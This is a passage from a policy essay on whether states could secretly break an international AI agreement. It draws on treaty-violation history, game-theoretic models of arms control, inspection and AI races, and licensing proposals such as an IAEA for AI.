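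China's own enforcement had missed most of the illegal CFC-11 production. Between 2010 and mid-2018, officials handled 14 cases involving the gas and seized 84 tonnes, according to China Daily. That total is little more than 1 percent of the extra CFC-11 that eastern China was emitting each year. The ministry then checked 1,172 companies but again found far less production than the air measurements implied.

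A government that wants to keep a treaty can use evidence from abroad to close illegal factories. In the whaling case, the same kind of evidence would have gone to the ministry that was organizing the fraud. This difference probably helps explain why the CFC-11 breach ended much sooner.

Either a company or a government could secretly break an AI limit. A company might exceed its permitted compute without telling its government, which would have good reason to stop it once another country passed on a warning. If the government were running the secret project itself, the same warning would give it a chance to hide the project more carefully. Other countries may not know at first whether the government is involved, because a state program can pose as a civilian enterprise, as the Soviet Union's Biopreparat did, and a government can let a company cheat by choosing not to look closely.

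### What can be inferred from known breaches

Nobody can work out how often states cheat by counting known breaches, because the count leaves out undetected breaches, which probably differ from the rest. Suppose outsiders eventually discover nine in ten breaches that leave an obvious physical trace and three in ten that do not. If ten of each kind occurred, historians would know of nine and three, and might wrongly conclude that states seldom cheat in ways that are hard to see.

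Political collapse and military defeat also affect which violations historians know about. Yablokov spoke after the Soviet Union had broken up, and inspectors got into Iraq's nuclear sites after it lost a war. Governments that have kept their archives closed may have cheated just as much. But treaties that are kept attract less attention than broken ones, so a list of famous violations makes cheating look more common than it is. We have no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

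In the early 1990s, several scholars of international law and politics found that states generally kept their regulatory agreements, even with little enforcement. They concluded that most violations came from unclear rules or a lack of money and expertise, and that help and discussion worked better than punishment. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) replied that states mostly choose to sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. It calls a treaty "deep" if it requires a large change.

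In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and can punish cheating by raising tariffs again. Two rounds of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement.

Downs and colleagues considered the Montreal Protocol shallow because most of the reductions in CFC emissions had come before countries ratified it. The CFC-11 breach came later, under a complete ban that required more of the remaining producers. Downs and colleagues' example of an ambitious agreement was the Washington naval treaty, which had more compliance problems than any other arms treaty. Japan broke it, and so did the United States, which had two aircraft carriers that each weighed nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000.

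A ban on frontier training runs would be a deep agreement, because the leading companies would otherwise go ahead with them. States' good record of keeping ordinary treaties is therefore weak evidence that they would keep this one. But Downs and colleagues assume that states are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, and they concede that their argument fails if such situations are rare. In a trust dilemma, states could keep even a deep agreement with little punishment, provided they could reassure each other.

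The known cases show that a large state can hide a violation for decades, even when thousands of people are involved. They also suggest what makes early discovery more likely, but there are too few of them to prove it.

Outsiders found the Krasnoyarsk radar and the new CFC-11 within about three to five years. Neither violator could conceal the physical evidence, and outsiders were already monitoring. Scientists had measured CFC-11 since the 1970s, so they knew what a normal decline looked like. Whale populations were physical evidence too, but much of the information about them came from the whalers, and legal hunting was also reducing the populations.

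Insiders were a less dependable source. Thousands of Soviet sailors, inspectors and biologists knew about the illegal whaling, yet it stayed secret until the Soviet government fell. Chinese foam executives, by contrast, talked to foreign investigators within months. Whether a secret gets out seems to depend less on how many people know it than on what will happen to them if they tell.

AI training has some of the features that made early discovery possible. Outsiders can observe a large data center's building, power supply and waste heat, but a forbidden calculation releases no gas that would distinguish it from a permitted one. They might instead notice that a country has many more chips than its declared work requires, just as the Soviet Union had four whaling fleets when two could have filled its quota. Rivals would then have to demand an explanation, which the other whaling nations failed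 to do.

A secret corporate training run might leak quickly, because many AI researchers work for private companies, change jobs often and know people at competing laboratories. A military project could impose much stricter secrecy.

Even a leak that exposed cheating on an AI agreement might come too late. The ozone layer could withstand a five-year delay between the first illegal emissions and their discovery, but the seven-month American lead in AI that Finke estimates could disappear much sooner.

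## 1995 to 2025: why rivals seldom accept inspection

A state that fears it will discover a secret project too late could ask to inspect its rival's data centers. Since the mid-1990s, political scientists have worked out why governments usually refuse, and why the suspicion that remains can lead to war.

### Promises that a stronger state would break

War destroys things both sides want, so some peaceful division should always be better for both than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One answer is that they hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms. The other is the commitment problem, which arises when a state cannot bind itself to a bargain it will later have the power and a reason to break.

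Suppose State A is growing stronger and State B is not. B would accept peace if A could guarantee today's terms forever. But A will be able to demand more once it is stronger, and B will have to give in. B may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are still good, even if it doesn't expect A ever to attack. German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would push harder against their ally Austria in the Balkans. A Russian promise of restraint would have done little to reassure them, because nobody could have enforced it.

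Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for states that care about the future almost as much as the present. Let Δ be the expected rise in A's chance of winning a war, and d the share of the disputed benefits that a war would destroy. B attacks if

Δ(1 − d) > d

Suppose A and B are dividing some benefits, war would destroy 20 percent of them, and A's chance of winning is now 40 percent. By fighting now, B can expect 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent of the original benefits. If A's chance will rise to 60 percent, B will later have to concede 48 percent to avoid war, leaving it with 52, so it waits. If A's chance will rise to 70 percent, B will have to concede 56 percent, leaving it with 44, so it attacks. Both sides would have done better than war with a permanent split of 55 for B and 45 for A, but B could not trust A to stick to it once A grew stronger.

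Powell shows that the same logic applies when the thing conceded is a source of power. Fearon had found that two states can trade a series of small concessions without fighting if each one shifts the military balance only slightly. But a state may fight rather than make a single concession that would shift the balance sharply, as giving up a mountain pass might. Jervis's advice to split a large bargain into small ones would therefore be less useful for AI if one step in its development brought a sudden military advantage.

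Fearon suggests that a rising state can sometimes avoid being attacked by limiting its own new strength. A country that leads in AI would do something similar by accepting a limit. He also doubts that a pure trust dilemma would trouble two governments for long, since they could talk to each other. But talk will not reassure a government that suspects its rival of lying about a secret program.

### Attacking on suspicion

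Shifts in power often come from a decision to arm, which a state can hide. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, find that if a rival could see such decisions perfectly, the threat of attack would deter them and peace would hold. If the rival cannot, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of arming.

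In a simplified example with invented numbers, A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B has started a secret weapons program. If there is a program, A's spies have a 50 percent chance of finding proof, but they find nothing. Out of ten such situations, B would have no program in six, a program the spies miss in two, and a program the spies find in two. Finding nothing rules out the last two, so the chance of a program falls to two in eight, or 25 percent.

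Suppose A initially sees a 40 percent chance that B has a secret weapons program, and A's spies would find half of such programs. If they find nothing, the chance falls to 25 percent. A would lose 10 if B finished a program and 2 by launching an attack certain to stop it, so A should attack whenever the chance is above 20 percent. It therefore attacks, although B has no program in three out of four such cases. If the spies could find 80 percent of programs, finding nothing would lower the chance to about 12 percent, and A would hold off. It would also hold off if attacking meant a loss of 3, or if a finished program meant a loss of only 5. In the full model, B anticipates all this when it decides whether to arm, so the initial 40 percent is not fixed.

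David Lake, discussing the model in the political science blog Duck of Minerva, thought it added new insights into the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The case for applying it to AI depends heavily on how dangerous an attack would be for the attacker. Karl Mueller considers this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. A large strike on American or Chinese data centers would risk a major war, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Deniable sabotage or a deniable cyberattack would be much less dangerous for the attacker but would probably do less damage. Mueller stresses that leaders will act on what they believe AI can do, and he advises the leading country not to exaggerate AI's military potential. In the same collection, Fearon doubts that AI will undo nuclear deterrence, but a government that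 feared otherwise could still attack.

Inspection seems to offer a solution because it could clear an innocent state of suspicion. It also makes secret weapons work more expensive, and a second article in Duck of Minerva argues that this would make a promise not to build weapons easier to believe.

### How much a state can afford to reveal

A state can prove that it is not arming by letting its rival inspect it, so the fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security, because what inspectors see may help the rival win a war or an arms race. The same trade-off had troubled the Soviet Union in the test-ban talks.

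In their model, A and B divide a benefit worth 1 every year. A offers B a share, and B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer and whether to try to arm in secret. An attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s. If it succeeds, both sides learn of it and B can demand a larger share. If it fails, A detects it with probability m, which is higher when B is open to monitoring. At any point A can turn to costly conflict, ranging from building up its own forces to an invasion.

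Without a deal, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A either puts up with it or turns to conflict. B stays closed to keep A from using what it would learn. The appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article points out that B is not hiding its plans, since A already knows that B will try to arm.

In a deal, A offers B a larger share for not arming, and withdraws it if B is caught. Let V be the value of all present and future benefits and w, as before, the weight a state gives to next year. A expects a from a conflict and B expects b, or n if it has already armed. If the two would otherwise end up in conflict, the deal deters secret arming when

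w[s + m(1 − s)](V − a − b) ≥ ws(n − b) − c

The right side is what B can expect to gain from one attempt. On the left, V − a − b is what A and B save by avoiding conflict, which is the most A can offer B as a reward. B loses that reward if the attempt is discovered. Coe and Vaynman call this condition the transparency requirement, and it sets a minimum for m.

If B lets inspectors in, a second condition applies. A's expected payoff from conflict rises to a′, because it can use what the inspectors see. B can respond by expelling them and arming openly. The deal survives only if

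w(V − a′) ≥ w[sn + (1 − s)b] − c

The left side is the most B can get from the deal once A receives enough to keep it from exploiting what it has learned. The right side is what B can expect if it refuses inspection. This condition is the security requirement, and it sets a maximum for openness.

To illustrate with invented numbers, let V = 10, w = 0.9, a = 5.5, b = 4, n = 8, and s = c = 0.1. B's expected gain from an attempt is 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 − 0.1, or 0.26. To deter B, A must be able to catch at least 53 percent of failed attempts. If A's satellites and spies catch only 30 percent, B has to admit inspectors. The table assumes that B loses whatever A gains in a conflict from the inspectors' information.

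| What extra detection costs B | Least detection A needs | Most detection B can allow |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 points shift 0.05 from B to A | 56% | 72% |
| Every 10 points shift 0.10 from B to A | 60% | 51% |

In the first row, any level of detection between 56 and 72 percent makes a deal possible. In the second row, any inspection good enough for A is too dangerous for B, although both would be better off without the conflict.

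Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether B was complying. This holds even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would see the cheating begin and respond as it would have without a deal, so it would have lost nothing by signing. This result is less reassuring for a mutual limit on AI, because a state that had stopped its own training runs might need longer to respond.

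### What the inspectors would have seen

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on interwar disarmament, the Cold War and Iraq after 1991. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much the rivals would have saved if inspection had been safer.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow a battleship through years of construction, so no country had to admit inspectors. The British Admiralty thought spies might miss a small excess in tonnage but would notice a large one, which is consistent with Japan secretly building heavy cruisers over the limit. Aircraft were harder to police because a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers.

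Close supervision of Germany after 1918 had shown that inspectors could enforce limits on armies and aircraft, and France wanted inspections in any wider agreement. Britain refused to accept inspections at home. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the minister in charge of the navy worried about exposing "the bareness of the cupboard". If inspectors had revealed the shortage, France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to help it against Germany. American officials feared that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about the defenses of the Philippines.

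Investigators later established that Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996. Yet it kept blocking inspectors, nearly always at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programs also ran his bodyguard. The United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had placed agents on inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding something.

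Debs and Monteiro argued that inspectors could never have proved that Iraq had no weapons programs. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors could have proved it, as an American-led team did after the invasion. Their account of Saddam's motives is persuasive up to a point, but keeping the inspectors out was also extremely dangerous for him and helped bring on the war that removed him.

The Cold War evidence is stronger because some negotiations failed and later succeeded on similar terms. A 1964 proposal to freeze long-range missiles failed. By the SALT I agreement of 1972, satellites had become good enough to count missile silos from space. In the early 1980s, in the talks that led to the INF Treaty, American negotiators proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. The US government then decided that it could not accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have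 learned about American stealth technology and radar.

The two sides eventually settled on less intrusive inspection, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognize a banned missile without revealing details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The reduced access left gaps, as Russia's 9M729 missile illustrates.

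The model assumes that both sides would gain from a deal if they could check it safely, so it does not explain a case like Stalin's in 1946.

### Missile silos and fermenters

In 2023 Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe used two variables to assess which technologies make the trade-off worst. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, which affects how closely inspectors must look. The second is how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces, which affects how much else inspectors will learn.

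Daley illustrates the difference by comparing missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in place and has no civilian purpose, so satellites can count silos. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may be full of trade secrets. This is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate, although governments also disagreed over export controls and biodefense research.

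Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since a civilian enrichment plant can also make bomb material. But inspecting such a plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. According to Vaynman and Volpe, this is why many states could accept IAEA inspections.

Governments can also make military and civilian uses of a technology easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos, where they could survive an attack, while still launching space rockets from open pads. The change helped inspectors, although that was not its purpose.

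### AI in the "dead zone"

In their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI does badly on both variables, which puts it in the "dead zone" for arms control. A system that manages supply chains can also help to coordinate drones. To check what a model is for, inspectors might need its code, training data and details of how the armed forces use it, which would reveal a great deal about the country's military and economy. They therefore reject the idea of an IAEA for AI.

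Instead, it proposes that governments stop trying to limit AI itself and focus on keeping military systems recognizable. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set common standards. Military AI might have to carry a verifiable watermark, run on special chips or isolated networks, and explain its decisions in a form people can audit. States outside the cartel would have to adopt the standards to buy military AI from its members.

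Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join the scheme for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers and could refuse to buy from firms outside it. The American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets might have cost it $600 million a year. Governments can also provide enforcement that firms could not afford, as customs agencies do for the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds.

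The cartel would not do the job of a binding limit, because its members could keep training larger models. It also shares some of a binding limit's weaknesses. A state building a secret military system could leave out the watermark, and the audits that might catch it would require access that states are reluctant to give. Vaynman and Volpe concede in a footnote that the cartel would fail if a state could keep a secret advantage for long or gain a great deal from it. They assume that the leading powers will reach major AI advances at about the same time and that companies will make most breakthroughs public. A government that shared those assumptions would have less reason to fear secret cheating.

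Vaynman and Volpe's case against limits is stronger for some limits than for others. Daley places the largest training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology in how easy they are to monitor. The clusters are conspicuous industrial sites, and their chips come from a concentrated supply chain. Vaynman and Volpe think AI lacks such choke points, and they cite the Chinese company DeepSeek's competitive models as evidence that American chip controls have not worked. But even if the controls don't stop a rival, they may make its chips easier to count.

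Coe and Vaynman make a similar distinction for nuclear weapons. A ban on producing bomb material covers a few large, slow plants that are hard to disguise. Checking a ban on turning that material into weapons would require searching military bases for small, quick jobs that look like ordinary explosives tests. A cap on the size of data centers resembles the first ban, and a rule on how a model may be used resembles the second. A cap on the computation in a single training run falls in between, because outsiders cannot see how a data center's chips are divided among jobs.

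Daley expects that inspectors checking that division might also learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do intelligence work. He wants monitoring that reveals only whether a country is complying, as the missile-factory sensor was designed to do, but admits that nobody has shown it would work against a determined state.

Governments could reduce the risk of exposing secret work by moving it out of the data centers they open to inspection. But the closed sites would be a natural place to hide a forbidden training run, just as Saddam Hussein's palaces were a natural place to look for weapons. Rivals could tolerate those sites only if they could tell from outside that the sites were too small for such a run.

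## 2013 to 2024: models of an AI race and the first licensing proposals

Whether a state should accept the risks of inspection depends partly on how bad a race without limits would be. The games described so far assigned the race a fixed payoff. In 2013, three researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published a model in which each competitor chooses its own precautions, and used it to calculate how dangerous the race becomes. A journal published the model in 2016, and later researchers have mostly kept its basic idea while changing its assumptions.

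### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

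Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its average payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The second option is at least as good when s is no more than Δ / e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it chooses

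s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. With e at 0.6 and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes half of the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. A lead of 0.6 or more removes the danger. If the teams are level, both abandon precautions entirely.

The model contains no agreements, but one can be added to the same example. If both teams promised full precautions, the leader would win safely and the laggard would get 0.4. By secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.7, the laggard could win and average 0.7. In an open race it would get only 0.2. The detection formula gives (0.7 − 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.6, so deterring the laggard requires a 60 percent chance of catching it in time. The leader has no reason to cheat. If e were 1, the laggard would get nothing from either the agreement or the race, so only certain detection would deter it.

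Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when e is 1 and μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them usually increase the danger. The winner is also more likely to be reckless when teams know each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners on safety, so the winner does so only when every team is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the winner cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often.

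Even in this model, openness can lower the risk. If e and μ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster with two teams is 67 percent when capabilities are public and 78 percent when they are private. When μ is low, cutting corners matters more than ability, so a team that does not know its rival's capabilities has good reason to cut corners.

### Dangerous laggards

In the 2013 model, each team makes a single choice and cannot wait for the technology to become safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) added the option to wait. In its model, two states gradually learn how a technology works. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Waiting makes a later attempt safer, but the rival may win first.

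A simplified example with invented numbers shows when a laggard will risk rushing. Suppose its rival is certain to win if it waits. If it rushes, it has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise its rival wins. A disaster counts as a loss of 1 and a rival's victory as a loss of e. The expected loss is e from waiting and 0.2 + 0.5e from rushing, so the laggard rushes if e is above 0.4. If rushing gave it only a 5 percent chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, e would have to be above 0.8.

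A weak or only moderately hostile laggard therefore holds back, and the shared risk rises if it catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that catching up lowers the risk when the laggard is very hostile and not far behind. Such a laggard takes large risks while it trails and becomes more careful once it draws level, because it can then win without taking such large risks. These results for close races are much less gloomy than the 2013 model's, largely because states can wait. The analysis assumes that waiting makes the technology safer, and it describes the safest outcome the two states could settle on, so real governments might do worse.

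Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful technology at every stage if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Above 17 percent the laggard holds back, and above about 20 percent the leader does too. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, although a much larger cut would still help. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until those results can reduce the risk substantially.

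### When knowing a rival's position helps

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. If a state's performance, meaning its capability minus its safety, exceeds its rival's by L, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−mL))

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6 and 98 percent when m is 20. A higher m usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners buys a better chance of victory. When m is close to zero, neither state takes any risk.

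The effect of openness also depends on m. In an example with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Learning a rival's position may reveal a wide gap, which lets both states relax, or a narrow one, which tempts both to cut corners. When m is low, luck matters so much that even a narrow gap provides little temptation, so openness helps overall. The threshold of 6 applies only to this example. The added danger from openness also does not keep growing as m rises. For the same settings, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which correspond to an infinitely high m, give a risk of about 49 percent with either kind of information.

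Some of Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases fit the model better than others. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted about Soviet long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, when it had 40 of these missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the buildup. But the United States kept building after it discovered its lead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

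The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 better illustrates the danger of openness. The United States had been developing a satellite without much urgency, but it hurried once the Soviet Union had publicly shown what it could do. An American launch failed in December, and another succeeded in January. Better information might have reduced the danger in the case of the atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb helped push the American project forward, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support it if he had known Germany would fail.

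These results concern information about how far ahead or behind a rival is. Inspectors also check whether the rival is keeping an agreement, and evidence that it is makes a state less likely to cheat out of fear. But the same visits might reveal that the rival is only weeks behind, and if the agreement then collapsed, both states would start a race knowing that it was close. This strengthens Daley's case for monitoring that reveals only whether a country is complying.

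Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust and so make an agreement harder to reach, even where secrecy would make an unrestricted race safer. Governments may also be unable to keep their position secret, because spies could expose it. According to Stafford and colleagues, a world without secrets would turn some weak laggards into capable ones, which could greatly increase the risk.

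### What later models changed

In the 2013 model, only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues also examined races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution. This can halve the precautions each state takes if neither knows its capability, enmity is at its maximum, and both states' tests matter equally. The result is relevant to AI because a company can cause harm with a model that is never the world's best.

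*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every competitor equally. Stafford and colleagues tried a version in which it hurts only the state that causes it, and their main results still held. In that version, a state may still take risks because it hates losing, but it no longer has a reason to rush to stop a reckless rival from deploying first.

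Later researchers disagreed about whether the threat of a worse shared disaster would restrain the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states take at least as many precautions when a disaster would harm them more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which a large enough advantage for the winner makes rivals deploy early, no matter how bad the disaster would be. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, by contrast, winning alone is worth less than joint restraint.

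None of the three race models includes an agreement that a state could break. Emery-Xu and colleagues left this for future work, and Gan took it up in 2026 with a model of monitoring and the time left to respond. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warned governments against exaggerating how quickly AI would advance, citing experts who thought human-level systems were decades away. Progress since then has been much faster than those experts expected. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' reasoning, a government that now expects rapid and predictable progress will probably think the race is more decisive, and will be more willing to cut corners on safety.

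In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The two sides can sometimes keep this pact without an outside enforcer, but when the prize for being first is large, they can do so only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers help with civilian nuclear power to states that forgo the bomb.

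### An IAEA for superintelligence

*Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, appeared six months after the company released ChatGPT. It says that the world will probably need an international authority similar to the IAEA for AI projects above a certain level of capability or compute. Projects below that level would need no license. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards and restrict their deployment. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting some of its rules, and individual countries could then make them law.

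Altman and his colleagues also suggested that governments might merge the leading projects or agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year. They hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make such rules practical. They did not specify a penalty for a country that stayed out or cheated.

They opposed trying to stop superintelligence altogether, partly because that would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. The objection also applies, with less force, to their own idea of capping the growth of AI capabilities, because the authority enforcing the cap would still have to find secret projects that exceeded it.

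The proposal for an IAEA for AI soon attracted criticism. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, pointed out that the IAEA can only refer violations to the UN Security Council, which may or may not act. The United States and China both have vetoes there, so a similar body for AI would be least able to act against the countries that matter most. Vaynman and Volpe later objected that inspectors would have to see too much.

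### Certifying governments instead of companies

In August 2023, a group led by Robert Trager, who helped write the 2022 and 2023 race models, proposed an alternative in which an International AI Organization would certify governments. National regulators would supervise their own companies, and the organization would check whether each regulator met agreed minimum standards. Because the organization's staff would have less direct contact with the companies, a government with leading laboratories would have less reason to fear that a rival was using the inspections to steal technology.

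Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country falls short of the UN agency's standards, it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related policies, so a country that wants access to the largest markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

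For AI, members could refuse to import any product that relied on AI from an uncertified country and stop selling that country specialized chips. A government might be tempted to keep trading with an uncertified country while others bore the cost of sanctions, so Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of each member's own certification. A small group of countries could start the scheme and admit others later.

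Under this plan, countries that stayed out would face trade sanctions, whereas the OpenAI proposal had not settled on a penalty for staying out. The same sanctions could help deter cheating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where cheating alone is worth 10, sanctions that reduced a caught cheater's payoff by another 4 would lower the required chance of timely detection from seven in eight to seven in twelve. But sanctions would also hurt the countries imposing them, and it would be hard to cut either the United States or China off from world trade. A state that completed its breakout before anyone noticed might not care about losing export markets.

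Other countries would also find the import ban harder to enforce than an airline ban. Officials can see an airliner from a banned country when it lands, whereas a machine part looks the same whether or not an AI system helped design it. Trager and colleagues discuss tracing products through their supply chains, as certifiers do with timber, but a company could use an uncertified model and keep no record.

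The plan's largest gap is that it deliberately leaves out AI systems built under a government's direct authority for its armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues limited the plan to civilian AI because private companies were building most of the leading models, and because arms control tends to be slow and often fails. They hoped that civilian rules would come sooner and give governments experience they could later apply to military AI. Until then, a state could hold a valid certificate and supervise its companies strictly while running a secret military project that broke none of the organization's rules.

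## 2025 and 2026: would a state gain from secretly breaking an AI agreement?

Whether a government would want to run such a project depends on what a lead in AI is worth. People who oppose binding limits usually think it is worth a great deal, because they expect a lead to make further gains easier, bring military superiority and perhaps become permanent. In the earlier notation, they think T, the payoff from being the only one to cheat, is very large.

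### The case that a lead would be decisive

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made this argument twice in 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he asked readers to imagine 50 million people appearing in one country around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He expects a data center running many copies of an advanced model to be similar. AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code, and he thought it might be only one or two years from building its successors without human help. The first country with such AI could use each generation to build the next, and its rivals might find it very hard to catch up.

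A lead in AI could compound. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that AI-run research doubles a country's speed every year, so that it makes 1 unit of progress in the first year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. If a rival starts a year later and follows the same path, the leader is 1 unit ahead after one year, 2 after two and 4 after three, although the rival is never more than a year behind. Without the doubling, the gap would stay at 1. The doubling may not last, because each advance could be harder than the one before. Even if it does, the leader has to use the gap before the rival reaches the same level.

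An agreement can create a lead without any such feedback. In an open race, a country pulls ahead only by working faster than its rival. If the rival keeps to a cap, a secret project gains ground every month. After three years, a project running at a third of normal speed would be ahead by a year of normal progress.

By June, Amodei was comparing a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). Finke estimates the American lead at only seven months, so the comparison fits a breach hidden for years better than it fits the present gap.

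Amodei concludes that if democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He would rather deny China advanced chips for a few years and use part of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. In a later essay, he also proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and withhold them from adversaries. Within the United States, however, he wants binding rules, including one that would let the government block the release of dangerous models.

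In 2024, as Katzke and Futerman note, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks.

Amodei bases his prediction about authoritarian countries on the technology's value and the lack of any way to enforce a limit. He presents no evidence that Chinese leaders would refuse a limit they could check, so better inspection would weaken his case.

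The history of the atomic bomb also gives some reason to doubt that a state would gain from cheating. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years but did not turn that monopoly into lasting supremacy. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out that the mathematician John von Neumann's proposal to bomb Moscow might have preserved the monopoly in theory, but nobody was going to do it. A state that cheated its way to a lead in AI would face a similar choice about whether to use it. However, an AI lead might be harder to lose because AI, unlike atomic bombs, could help design its own successors.

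A secret AI project might also leak. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, notes in the RAND and Perry World House collection by Kreps and colleagues that leading AI companies are years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated government hackers. A secret military project would probably have better security, but Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project.

### Would nuclear weapons still protect the loser?

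*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of military advantage that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its rivals in most ways, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it. With a "strategic monopoly", it could overcome even those weapons and dictate terms.

In his chapter of the RAND collection, James Fearon thinks a strategic monopoly is very unlikely because nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. AI would change this only if it let a country destroy almost all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets.

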